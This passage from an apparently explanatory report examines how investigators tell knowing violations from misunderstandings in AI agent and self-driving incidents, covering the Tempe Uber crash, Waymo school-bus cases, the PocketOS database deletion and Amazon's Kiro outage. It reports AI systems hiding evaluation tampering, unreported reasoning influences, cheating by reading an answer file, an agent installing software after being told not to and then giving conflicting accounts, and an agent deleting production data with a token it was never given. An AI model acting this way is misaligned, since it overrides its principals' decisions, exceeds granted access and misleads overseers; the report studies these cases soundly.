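Checking directly whether the model understood can be more informative. In another test, R1 had to report anything suspicious about an evaluation. It found a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself, explaining that the copy had replaced the questions with easy ones to keep the model out of autonomous weapons. R1 reported nothing suspicious in 46.9% of runs. When the note said that the copy had tampered for fun, R1 hid this in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood that the question covered the note. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, R1 hid it in 7.4% of runs. R1's failure to report the first note therefore looks much more like a knowing violation than a misunderstanding, and it depended heavily on who had done the tampering.

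### Varying twelve factors at once

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features of a situation independently, across 23 models and 11 simulated settings. In each setting the model could do something its operators would disapprove of, such as keeping a message from a chief executive. From 628,653 runs, they estimated the probability $p$ of such an action with

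$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}),$$

where $b$ is a baseline for the model and setting, and $c_i$ is the effect of feature $F_i$. A conflict between the model's goals and its operators' goals multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5, which would raise a 10% rate to about 14%. Explicit instructions to avoid actions that humans would disapprove of also had a large effect.

Six of the features, including threats to the model and human oversight, should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. They accounted for about half of the explained variation, and the share was between 30% and 70% in most models. But whether the forbidden action would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence against calculated violations.

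These averages come from settings that the researchers adjusted until models misbehaved, and nobody was harmed. Some of the misbehavior was mild. In one setting, recent Claude models counted as disobedient for not sending an urgent email, although they had often stopped to ask the user a question. A company can't use the averages to decide whether its own agent misread a rule.

### Reasoning written before the act

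Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and both studies of motives started by reading it. Researchers measure how much this reasoning reveals by putting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer.

The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) detects mentions by keyword, so a mention doesn't prove that the model recognised the hint's influence.

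The gap can be even wider for individual models. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in its reasoning 93.0% of the time but never in its answers. Two other models acknowledged them in their reasoning 97.8% of the time, but in their answers only 3.0% and 5.3% of the time. An investigator who has only the agent's messages to the user therefore lacks most of the useful evidence. Some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning. These experiments scored answers to questions, not harmful actions.

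Written reasoning can also influence what a model does. When Aditya and Gerson repeatedly replaced R1's sentences about the earlier copy of itself, R1 hid the tampering in 33.0% of runs, down from 46.9%. But reasoning can be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that one model reasoned so elaborately about being tested that it was hard to say whether the model believed it was in a test.

### Explanations and apologies

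*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident that caused real damage at a university laboratory. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro had recommended a software tool. A second agent relayed the lab head's decision not to install it, and the first agent acknowledged this. Six hours later, the lab head forwarded an article about the tool and, during the discussion, wrote "continué", by which he meant "keep talking". The agent replied "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began at once. It installed 107 unauthorised components and overwrote the list of its 17 original skills.

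The agent gave three accounts of this. When the lab head stopped it, it said it had misread "continue" as permission. It then told the second agent that the installation had failed because a component was missing. In a later structured interview, it described a policy violation and said the tool's benefits had surely invalidated the order to stand down. An investigator could conclude that this was a misunderstanding, an execution error or a knowing violation, depending on which account she read. Cuadros and Maiga rely on the system's records instead, and say that only a controlled experiment could isolate what the article contributed.

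Agents that delete data have apologised too, sometimes in great detail. An apology is useful evidence only if the agent would be less likely to write it after a different kind of failure. With $V$ for a knowing violation, $M$ for a misunderstanding and $A$ for an apology that admits to ignoring an instruction,

$$\frac{P(V\mid A)}{P(M\mid A)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(A\mid V)}{P(A\mid M)}.$$

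Suppose an agent writes such an apology after 90% of its knowing violations and 80% of its misunderstandings. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the apology raises the probability of a knowing violation from 50% to only 53%. These rates are invented, but an angry user and a deleted database give an agent plenty of reason to confess in either case.

Self-criticism is also a poor guide to how well a model understands its error. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to explain their mistakes in judging an author's age. The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. The model that described its own bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

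How an investigator asks also matters. Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated at a guessing game by reading the file that held the answer. When asked afterwards whether this was legitimate, it said yes about 80% of the time. When Aditya and Gerson described the same conduct in the third person, it never said yes. The model could evidently recognise the problem, but this doesn't show that it did so while cheating. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper that uses the same approach, found no signs that this model believed it was defying the user when it took shortcuts, but confounding factors limited confidence in that result.

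Some evidence favors self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for the best models, reading a model's explanation of one decision corrected about a third of the wrong predictions about its other decisions. But the information in an explanation may not be specific to the model that gave it. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's answers about itself tracked its behavior with a score of 0.24, while other models' answers about themselves tracked that behavior better, with a score of 0.35. An investigator can check for this by giving the log to a different model and asking why the agent acted as it did. If the two explanations match, the agent's own account has probably added little.

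### Looking inside the model

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains a decision in a separate computation from the one that made it. If the explanation leaves out a cause, the model may not have used that information when producing the explanation, or may have used it without mentioning it. Reading more transcripts can't show which happened, so researchers would have to examine the model's activations.

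For the deletion, investigators might train a probe, like the ones Zheng and colleagues used to find decisive steps, to detect whether the agent represented its command as forbidden. That would require labeled examples of genuine misreadings and genuine violations, which investigators struggle to tell apart. Researchers could deliberately train models to produce each kind, but a probe that works on those models might fail on an ordinary agent. There seem to be no published measurements of how well activations separate the two, and Aditya and Gerson did not look inside the models.

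## Attribution in robots and self-driving vehicles

Self-driving vehicles often leave clearer evidence of what went wrong than language models do, because many of them pass measurements through a chain of separate programs and record what each one produced. The usual chain has five stages:

| Stage | Job | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Measures the surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) | Images, distances and speeds |
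| Perception | Finds, tracks and classifies objects | Each object's type, position and speed |
| Prediction | Estimates where each object will go | Predicted paths |
| Planning | Chooses the vehicle's own path and speed | The planned manoeuvre |
| Control | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Commands and the vehicle's actual movement |

An error in any of the first three stages gives the planner wrong information about the situation, so it is a misunderstanding. An error in control is an execution error. Misread requests matter much less for a self-driving vehicle than for a coding agent, because a passenger usually asks only for a destination.

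The records can also show whether the system was driving at all. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman. The driver had overridden the self-driving mode, according to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) (McClenagan, 2026).

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's driving software, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline from the car's records:

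| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or not moving, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
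| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early, when she was about 107 metres away. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it didn't locate her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. The car slowed slightly shortly before the collision, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

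The predicted paths kept changing because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. It normally combined those positions with a typical goal for that type of object, such as following a lane. Although the woman was walking across the road the whole time, the software treated her as a new, stationary object each time it relabeled her. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would stay in that lane.

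The NTSB gives two explanations for why the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. In one passage, it says this happened because she was not at a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalking. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians but was not prepared for them to jaywalk, and it attributes the wrong labels to the difficulty of recognising objects. The first explanation implies that a design assumption needs to change, and the second that the classifier needs to improve.

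At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in such cases, so that the software could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. The car didn't alert the operator when this second began. Once the second ended, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began slowing gradually 0.2 seconds before impact.

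The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

### Which repairs would have prevented the death

The brakes and steering had no defect, and the system reported no sensor failure, so neither sensing nor control needed a repair. The evidence for repairing each of the other parts is as follows:

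| Repair | Would it have prevented the death? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classify her as a pedestrian throughout | Probably | The software could predict a crossing from the speed of a consistently classified pedestrian |
| Keep her motion history when the label changed | Possibly | No separate test |
| Brake without the one-second delay | Perhaps, by making the impact slower | Rough calculation from the recorded speeds |
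| Leave Volvo's own emergency braking on | Probably | No collision in 17 of 20 simulations |
| Have an attentive operator | Probably | She would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond |

Removing the braking delay, which seems like the most obvious fault, might not have saved her. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when it recognised the emergency. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and didn't let the braking increase by more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. To stop in time, the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, roughly a second earlier than it recognised the emergency. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was still predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. A correct prediction at that moment would have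 been just early enough for the car to stop.

Volvo had built its own emergency braking into the car, but Uber's system switched it off while in control of the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact, and the car would have avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. But a British research group, Thatcham Research, ran a physical test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided it or slowed significantly before hitting it.

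Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. By then, Uber had changed the software to allow for jaywalking and to keep an object's motion history when its label changed, and had begun removing the braking delay. The simulation shows that the later software would have prevented the death, but not which change was responsible.

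### What the Board concluded

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB discussed the wrong labels and the braking rules in its findings but left them out of its statement of probable cause.

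The Board's choice differs from the results of the repair tests, where the operator, classification and Volvo's braking all look like but-for causes. Each would have a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The choice makes more sense if it rests on an assumption about what is normal. The Board expected errors from software still under development, and Uber relied on the operator to catch them. Defining the decisive step as the point where failure became inevitable would also single out the operator, because she was the last one responsible for stepping in.

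But a company can't easily ensure that an operator stays attentive. The operator in this crash had already completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the NTSB describes people as very poor at watching automation for failures. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It also recorded its operators on video but rarely checked the footage. An engineer who read only the probable cause might replace the operator and leave the software unchanged, although the next operator could easily become distracted too.

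### A driverless car and a school bus

A more recent case involved a human decision even though the car had no operator inside. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, injuring no one.

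On these facts, the car drove on because of a misunderstanding, which came from a person's wrong reading of the scene. The right answer would presumably have kept the car waiting. A rule to stay put whenever the car detects a possible school bus might also have kept it waiting, and adding that rule would be a repair to planning. To judge the assistant's part in the error, investigators would need the images on the assistant's screen as well as the answer.

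Waymo's school bus incidents may have a different cause. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo acknowledged that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then moved off too early. The report also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, which suggests that a planning rule may have played a part. Waymo updated the software in 3,067 vehicles and said it had finished by mid-November 2025.

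The update in effect tested a repair across a whole fleet, and the violations continued. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked on 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after the update, and NHTSA has yet to determine their causes. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. These counts are weak evidence about the update's effect unless we also know how many school buses the cars met before and after it.

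The NTSB's investigation also remains open. It now includes an incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes another open case, in which a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child, who had come out quickly between two stopped cars, reported minor injuries. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15-mph zone. If its sensors couldn't have detected the child any sooner, the main question for attribution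 is whether its planner should have chosen a lower speed beside a queue of cars outside a school.

### Running a recorded accident again

Since nobody can safely repeat a crash, investigators test repairs to vehicles mostly in simulation:

1. Rebuild the road and everyone's movements from the recorded data.
2. Run the original software and check that the accident happens again.
3. Replace one module's output with a correct one, or change one setting, and let the later modules respond.
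4. See whether the accident still happens, and repeat with other changes.

For the Tempe crash, this would mean testing what happens if the software keeps the motion history, allows for jaywalking, or brakes without a delay, separately and in combination.

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) searches for the root causes of driving accidents by changing both the physical scene and the software. Its example is a Tesla that braked suddenly because it recognised a stop sign on a billboard. An investigator could remove the billboard from the simulation to confirm that it triggered the braking. But billboards are ordinary and harmless, so the repair has to be in the car. The investigator would then restore the billboard and look for a software setting that lets the car ignore it without ignoring real stop signs.

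Simulations of this kind become less certain once the car behaves differently from the original, because people might react to the change. In Volvo's simulation, the woman kept walking in a straight line at constant speed. In the 17 cases without a collision, the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its way. If she had stopped in alarm, the car might still have hit her, though at a lower speed. An investigator should therefore also vary how people respond, and report how often a repair works across those responses.

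### Scoring perception errors by their effect on the plan

A self-driving car makes many perception errors, and most don't matter. When the car is moving forward, missing an obstacle behind it is much less serious than missing one in front. Standard accuracy scores for perception mostly don't reflect this difference, so researchers have developed scores that measure how much an error changes the car's plan.

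*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) treats the planner as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, a number for how good its results are likely to be. In a simplified case with two actions, the planner's choice depends on

$$D = \mathbb{E}[U(\text{brake})] - \mathbb{E}[U(\text{continue})].$$

The car brakes if $D$, the expected utility of braking minus that of continuing, is positive. In an invented example, braking has an expected utility of −10 and continuing has −100 when perception is correct, so $D=90$. A perception error changes these to −14 and −4, so $D=-10$ and the car continues. The paper calls the part of an error that leaves such comparisons unchanged "planning-invariant" and the part that changes them "planning-critical". An error that lowered both utilities by 5 would be entirely planning-invariant.

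An earlier paper, *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), also scored detected objects by their influence on a planner. People without expertise agreed with its score significantly more often than with standard detection scores. This agreement is evidence that the score reflects which errors people consider serious, but it doesn't measure how accurately the score identifies the cause of a crash.

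In the Tempe case, a classification score would count "vehicle" and "bicycle" as two wrong labels. They had nearly the same effect on the planner, because both led to a predicted path along the next lane. The error critical to planning was the failure to predict that the pedestrian would enter the car's lane.

A score based on the plan also depends on the planner, so it can hide a perception error. During the second when Uber's software suppressed braking, a correct pedestrian label would probably have changed nothing, so the wrong label would have scored close to zero. If engineers then removed that one-second delay, the same wrong label could become dangerous. This is another form of entanglement between stages, so engineers have to score perception again whenever they change the planner.

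### Robots directed by language models

A household robot can misunderstand a request as well as a scene. The benchmark *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) separates four tasks for the language model directing such a robot. In goal interpretation, the model turns an instruction into a precise goal. In subgoal decomposition, it divides the goal into intermediate states. In action sequencing, it writes the actions. In transition modeling, it specifies what each action requires and changes.

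Suppose someone asks a robot for a clean cup on the table. A model that sets the goal as any cup on the table has misunderstood the request. A model that sets the right goal but plans to put the cup on the table before washing it has made a planning error. A model that doesn't know the robot must open the cupboard before taking out a cup has a wrong transition model, which will probably lead to a planning error too. *Embodied Agent Interface* notes that many systems combine some of these tasks, for example by interpreting a goal and writing the actions in one step. Testing the tasks separately can then reveal a weakness that a single success rate would hide.

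A low score for one ability doesn't show what went wrong in a particular accident. The four tasks also leave out physical execution, so if the robot chose the right actions but dropped the cup, the investigator would have to examine its sensing and movement.

The 2026 robot results described earlier, which cover failed tasks rather than accidents, suggest that no single stage accounts for most failures. RoboAgent's failures included both misread instructions and bad plans, whereas the service robot's plans were valid in all three of its failed runs.

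NovaPlan attributes a failure in handling objects to the first stage whose output is unusable. Applied to the Tempe crash, this rule would probably miss the labeling errors, because the prediction stage could use the labels "vehicle" and "bicycle" and produced plausible paths for both.

### Driving models trained end to end

Some developers train a single neural network to turn camera images directly into a path or into steering and braking. Such a network doesn't have to list objects or predict where each one will go. If the Tempe car had used one, the timeline might not have its last two columns. The record would show that the car continued at about 44 mph towards a woman in the road, but not whether the network had failed to detect her, predicted that she would stop or chosen the wrong response.

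Investigators could still test the safeguards around the model, such as Volvo's emergency braking and the operator. They could also change the scene in a simulation by removing the bicycle or adding a crosswalk. If the car then braked, they would know that the detail they changed affected its behavior. But they couldn't correct the prediction without changing the planning, or score perception errors by their effect on a separate planner.

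Some end-to-end models also output detected objects and predicted paths, which could restore part of the record. An investigator should first check that the driving depends on these outputs by changing one and seeing whether the planned path changes. If the model draws a correct box around a pedestrian but chooses its path from other internal signals, the box doesn't show that the planning was at fault.

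## Investigating harm done by software agents

Investigators of the Tempe crash had second-by-second records from the car's software and also examined Uber's decisions about operators and brakes. When a software agent destroys data, outsiders usually have only the customer's account, a supplier's statement and some press reports. The deletion of a company's database in April 2026 and an outage at Amazon in December 2025 are among the better documented cases. Both disrupted real services, so the evidence concerns harm rather than wrong answers.

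### Failed defences and inadequate controls

One of the two main ways accident investigators organise their findings is James Reason's Swiss cheese model from 1990, which pictures a system's defences as slices of cheese with holes in them. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, explain that the holes nearest the accident are "active failures", such as a worker's unsafe act, and those further back are "latent conditions", such as a gap in training or a badly designed tool. The holes open, close and move, and an accident happens when they line up. An investigator therefore traces events back from the accident and asks why each defence failed to prevent it.

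Investigators using the other approach look for the reasons the controls on the system were inadequate. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson proposed this approach, called STAMP (systems-theoretic accident model and processes), in her 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. She wanted accident models to go beyond blame and cover social and organisational factors too. In STAMP, whoever controls a process needs a suitable goal, a way to act, an accurate model of the process, and feedback about its current state. If one of these is missing, an accident can happen even though no part has broken. The coding agent that planned the bulk deletion had a goal and a way to act, but no feedback about which database its session had open.

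Leveson's method for applying STAMP to an accident is CAST (causal analysis based on systems theory), which has five steps:

1. Collect the basic facts.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, and what feedback they receive.
3. Examine how each component contributed, starting with the equipment.
4. Look for flaws that affected several components.
5. Plan improvements and check later whether they worked.

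MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies CAST to the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191 at Lexington, Kentucky. The crew took off from runway 26, which was too short for their aircraft, instead of runway 22. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. For each person or organisation, the analysis covers their safety responsibilities, the unsafe action they took, what they wrongly believed, and the circumstances that made the action seem reasonable.

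The pilots believed they were on runway 22. It was dark, the two runways looked alike, and their chart didn't show the current taxi route. The airport had faxed Comair a notice about this, but the airline's internal process left it out of the flight papers. The air traffic controller, who was tired and handling both tower and radar alone, cleared the flight for take-off while it was waiting at the wrong runway. An investigator who stopped at "the pilots used the wrong runway" would have missed the outdated chart, the omitted notice and the staffing.

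Wong and Pawlicki report that studies in healthcare found more causal factors with CAST than with root cause analysis, which follows a chain of events. But finding more factors doesn't necessarily make an analysis more accurate, and practitioners found CAST's diagrams hard to draw and understand.

The two models also suggest different repairs. An investigator using the Swiss cheese model will tend to add another check. But a second check often fails for the same reason as the first. In Wong and Pawlicki's example, a clinic adds a second physicist to check treatment plans, and both physicists miss the same error because they are short of time. When the second check works, people rarely notice that the first one failed, so the first can get worse for years.

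### Where the search for a root cause stops

Suppose the software company asks why its customers' records are gone. The agent ran a deletion on the live database because its plan had no step to check the database. Nobody had told the agent to include one because the monthly clean-up had always worked. An investigator could stop at any of these answers and call it the root cause. Critics of the term therefore object that it identifies where the investigator stopped looking rather than anything in the accident itself.

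Dekker (2017) objects in *The Field Guide* that accidents have no root or primary cause, only several factors that are "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". This is slightly overstated, because when the planner and the executor both name the live database, neither error is necessary for the harm. But it fits most of the accidents described here, in which any one of several corrections would have prevented the harm.

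People also tend to stop investigating at predictable points. The software engineering blog Kitchen Soap (2012) criticizes engineers for looking for the one place where a human touched something and blaming it. Another common stopping point is a broken rule. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) argues that people also break rules before work that ends well, so finding a violation in an accident report proves little. Errors in agents' logs also prove little, since most successful runs contain some.

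A repair needs a target, and an engineer can't fix "several jointly sufficient factors". Kitchen Soap acknowledges that this is why engineers want a single cause. But the best target needn't be the first error or the worst one. *The Reasons for Accidents*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, retells Leveson's example from the late nineteenth century, when about 16,000 American railway workers died in seven years while coupling trains. Managers blamed the workers' mistakes. The workers may well have made mistakes, but the death rate fell after the government changed the job by outlawing coupling by hand.

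An investigator can choose what to repair by asking what each repair would prevent and who could make it, without claiming to have found the root cause. To keep investigators from stopping too early, the root cause method of the US Department of Veterans Affairs requires them to identify a preceding cause for every human error, and it doesn't accept a breach of procedure as a root cause. An investigator could apply the same rule to an agent's errors.

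### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live database those companies relied on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder published a long account the next day.

Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found an access token, which works like a password, in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send the deletion command. The database was gone nine seconds later, apparently along with its backups.

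On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data, as Crane confirmed in a follow-up post on 27 April (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than his first account suggests, though his customers still spent a weekend on emergency work.

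When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. If that is true, the agent misunderstood its situation. But agents' explanations after the fact are weak evidence, and Crane published nothing the agent wrote before it ran the command. If the agent had noted beforehand that the volume might be shared with production and gone ahead anyway, the guess would be a planning error.

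Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It could have reported the mismatch and waited, but it planned a permanent deletion and looked for a credential that nobody had given it for the task. This was a planning error even if the agent assumed that only test data was at risk. Both the false assumption and the plan pass the but-for test, because the assumption would have done no harm without the plan to delete, and the plan would have destroyed only test data if the assumption had been true.

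It is less clear whether the agent broke a rule. It quoted an instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asks for them, and wrote that it had violated it. But the deletion wasn't a command in git, which is a program that tracks versions of code. The agent did violate the instruction's obvious purpose, and it also cited a rule against guessing. Still, a company that wants to forbid all unrequested deletions should state that rule explicitly.

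The agent sent Railway a command to delete one volume, identified by a code, and Railway carried it out as written. The agent could still have made an execution error if it meant to delete a staging volume but copied the wrong code. To rule that out, an investigator would need to see where the agent got the code and how the source described the volume.

**Missing safeguards**

Railway's programming interface (API) did not require confirmation before deleting a volume. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that a volume deleted from the web dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. The command also removed the ordinary backups from view. Railway had separate offsite backups, which Crane evidently didn't know about when he wrote his post. Railway has since added the 48-hour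 delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

CAST's questions about each component give roughly these answers:

| Component | Unsafe action | Mistaken belief | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete | Only staging would be affected (its own later account) | It had written rules, but nothing blocked the call |
| PocketOS | Left a powerful token where the agent could read it | The token was only good for managing web domains | Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created it |
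| Railway | Deleted the volume immediately | Anyone who calls the API knows what they are deleting | It had built the API for engineers and their scripts |
| Cursor | Let the command run without approval | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row has little detail because it lacks Cursor's account. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that neither Cursor nor Anthropic answered a request for comment. Crane points out that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but the public accounts don't explain whether those guardrails were switched off, failed, or didn't cover this kind of call.

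### The dispute over the token

Crane and Railway disagree about the credential. Crane says PocketOS created the token only to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could delete volumes. He says every Railway token can do everything, and customers have asked for tokens with narrower permissions for years. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed. A token can cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project, down to a single environment. This one covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

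Both may be right, because most of the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, whereas Crane wanted to restrict what it could do. PocketOS probably had to manage domains in its live environment, so a token confined to that environment might still have been able to delete the live volume. Abdelwahab doesn't address this. Only his last option, a login system for outside apps, comes with permissions for particular actions.

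Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions and had called a "legacy endpoint", an older part of the API. Both descriptions favor Railway. Crane and Abdelwahab both report that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody gave it to the agent. The immediate deletion was also known behavior. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, a customer reported deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS case. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and cited the company's current documentation.

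The customer in that thread blamed their own mistake, not an agent's. The missing delay was therefore a danger when people deleted data too, and repairing Cursor alone would not have added it. But the delay wouldn't help with every deletion. Another customer, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for the same help after erasing data with a command inside the database. They were told that this was a very different situation because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of whole volumes. The coding agent that cleared out "old test customers" also deleted records inside a database, so its victims might not have got them back.

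### Amazon's Kiro outage

Amazon and its critics disagree about a similar case. In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* described a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. Kiro had decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that the changes had not required a second person's approval.

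Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed the outage on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

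Amazon's argument shows that the permissions were a cause, but it doesn't rule out Kiro's decision as another. Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, and if Kiro had decided differently, it wouldn't have attempted the deletion at all. Each cause would have a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, so the incident can be both a "user error" and an "AI error".

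Amazon's position is stronger as advice about what to fix. The tighter access controls and mandatory peer review it introduced afterwards guard against mistakes by engineers as well as agents, while improving Kiro's judgment would help only when Kiro is doing the work. But Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the tool. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and some Amazon employees were already sceptical about AI tools.

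These accounts don't show which stage failed. Engineers sometimes delete and rebuild an environment on purpose, which may be a good plan in a test environment. Kiro misunderstood the situation if it mistook the environment for a test one, but planned badly if it had correctly identified that customers were using the service. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem that might show which stage failed, but hasn't published it.

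The Financial Times and Amazon disagreed even about the number of incidents. The newspaper reported a second outage involving another AI tool, and Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false". An Amazon spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in the company.

Public databases can introduce errors. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry marked as AI-generated, says that Kiro made "unauthorized changes", but the newspaper's sources said engineers had allowed it to make changes. The difference matters for attribution because exceeding permissions is a different fault from using them badly.

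### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators would need to analyse incidents better. It sorts causes into three groups: system factors, such as training and the developer's standing instructions; contextual factors, such as a vague request or an overly powerful tool; and the agent's own "cognitive errors", which are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution.

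Ezell and colleagues' classification is close to the division between misunderstanding, planning and execution, except that it lists misreading the user's intentions under decision-making. An agent that misread the word "old" and an agent that planned a bulk deletion without checks could therefore get the same label, as they could under several of the failure taxonomies.

To find out which factors were at work, investigators need three kinds of information. Activity logs should contain everything that went into and came out of each component, including the model's written reasoning. System documentation should give the exact version, its settings and recent changes, and in serious cases investigators may need access to the system itself so that they can reconstruct the incident. Information about tools should cover what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and what state it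 was in before and after. Here is how much of this the public has for the two cases:

| Information | PocketOS | Kiro outage |
|---|---|---|
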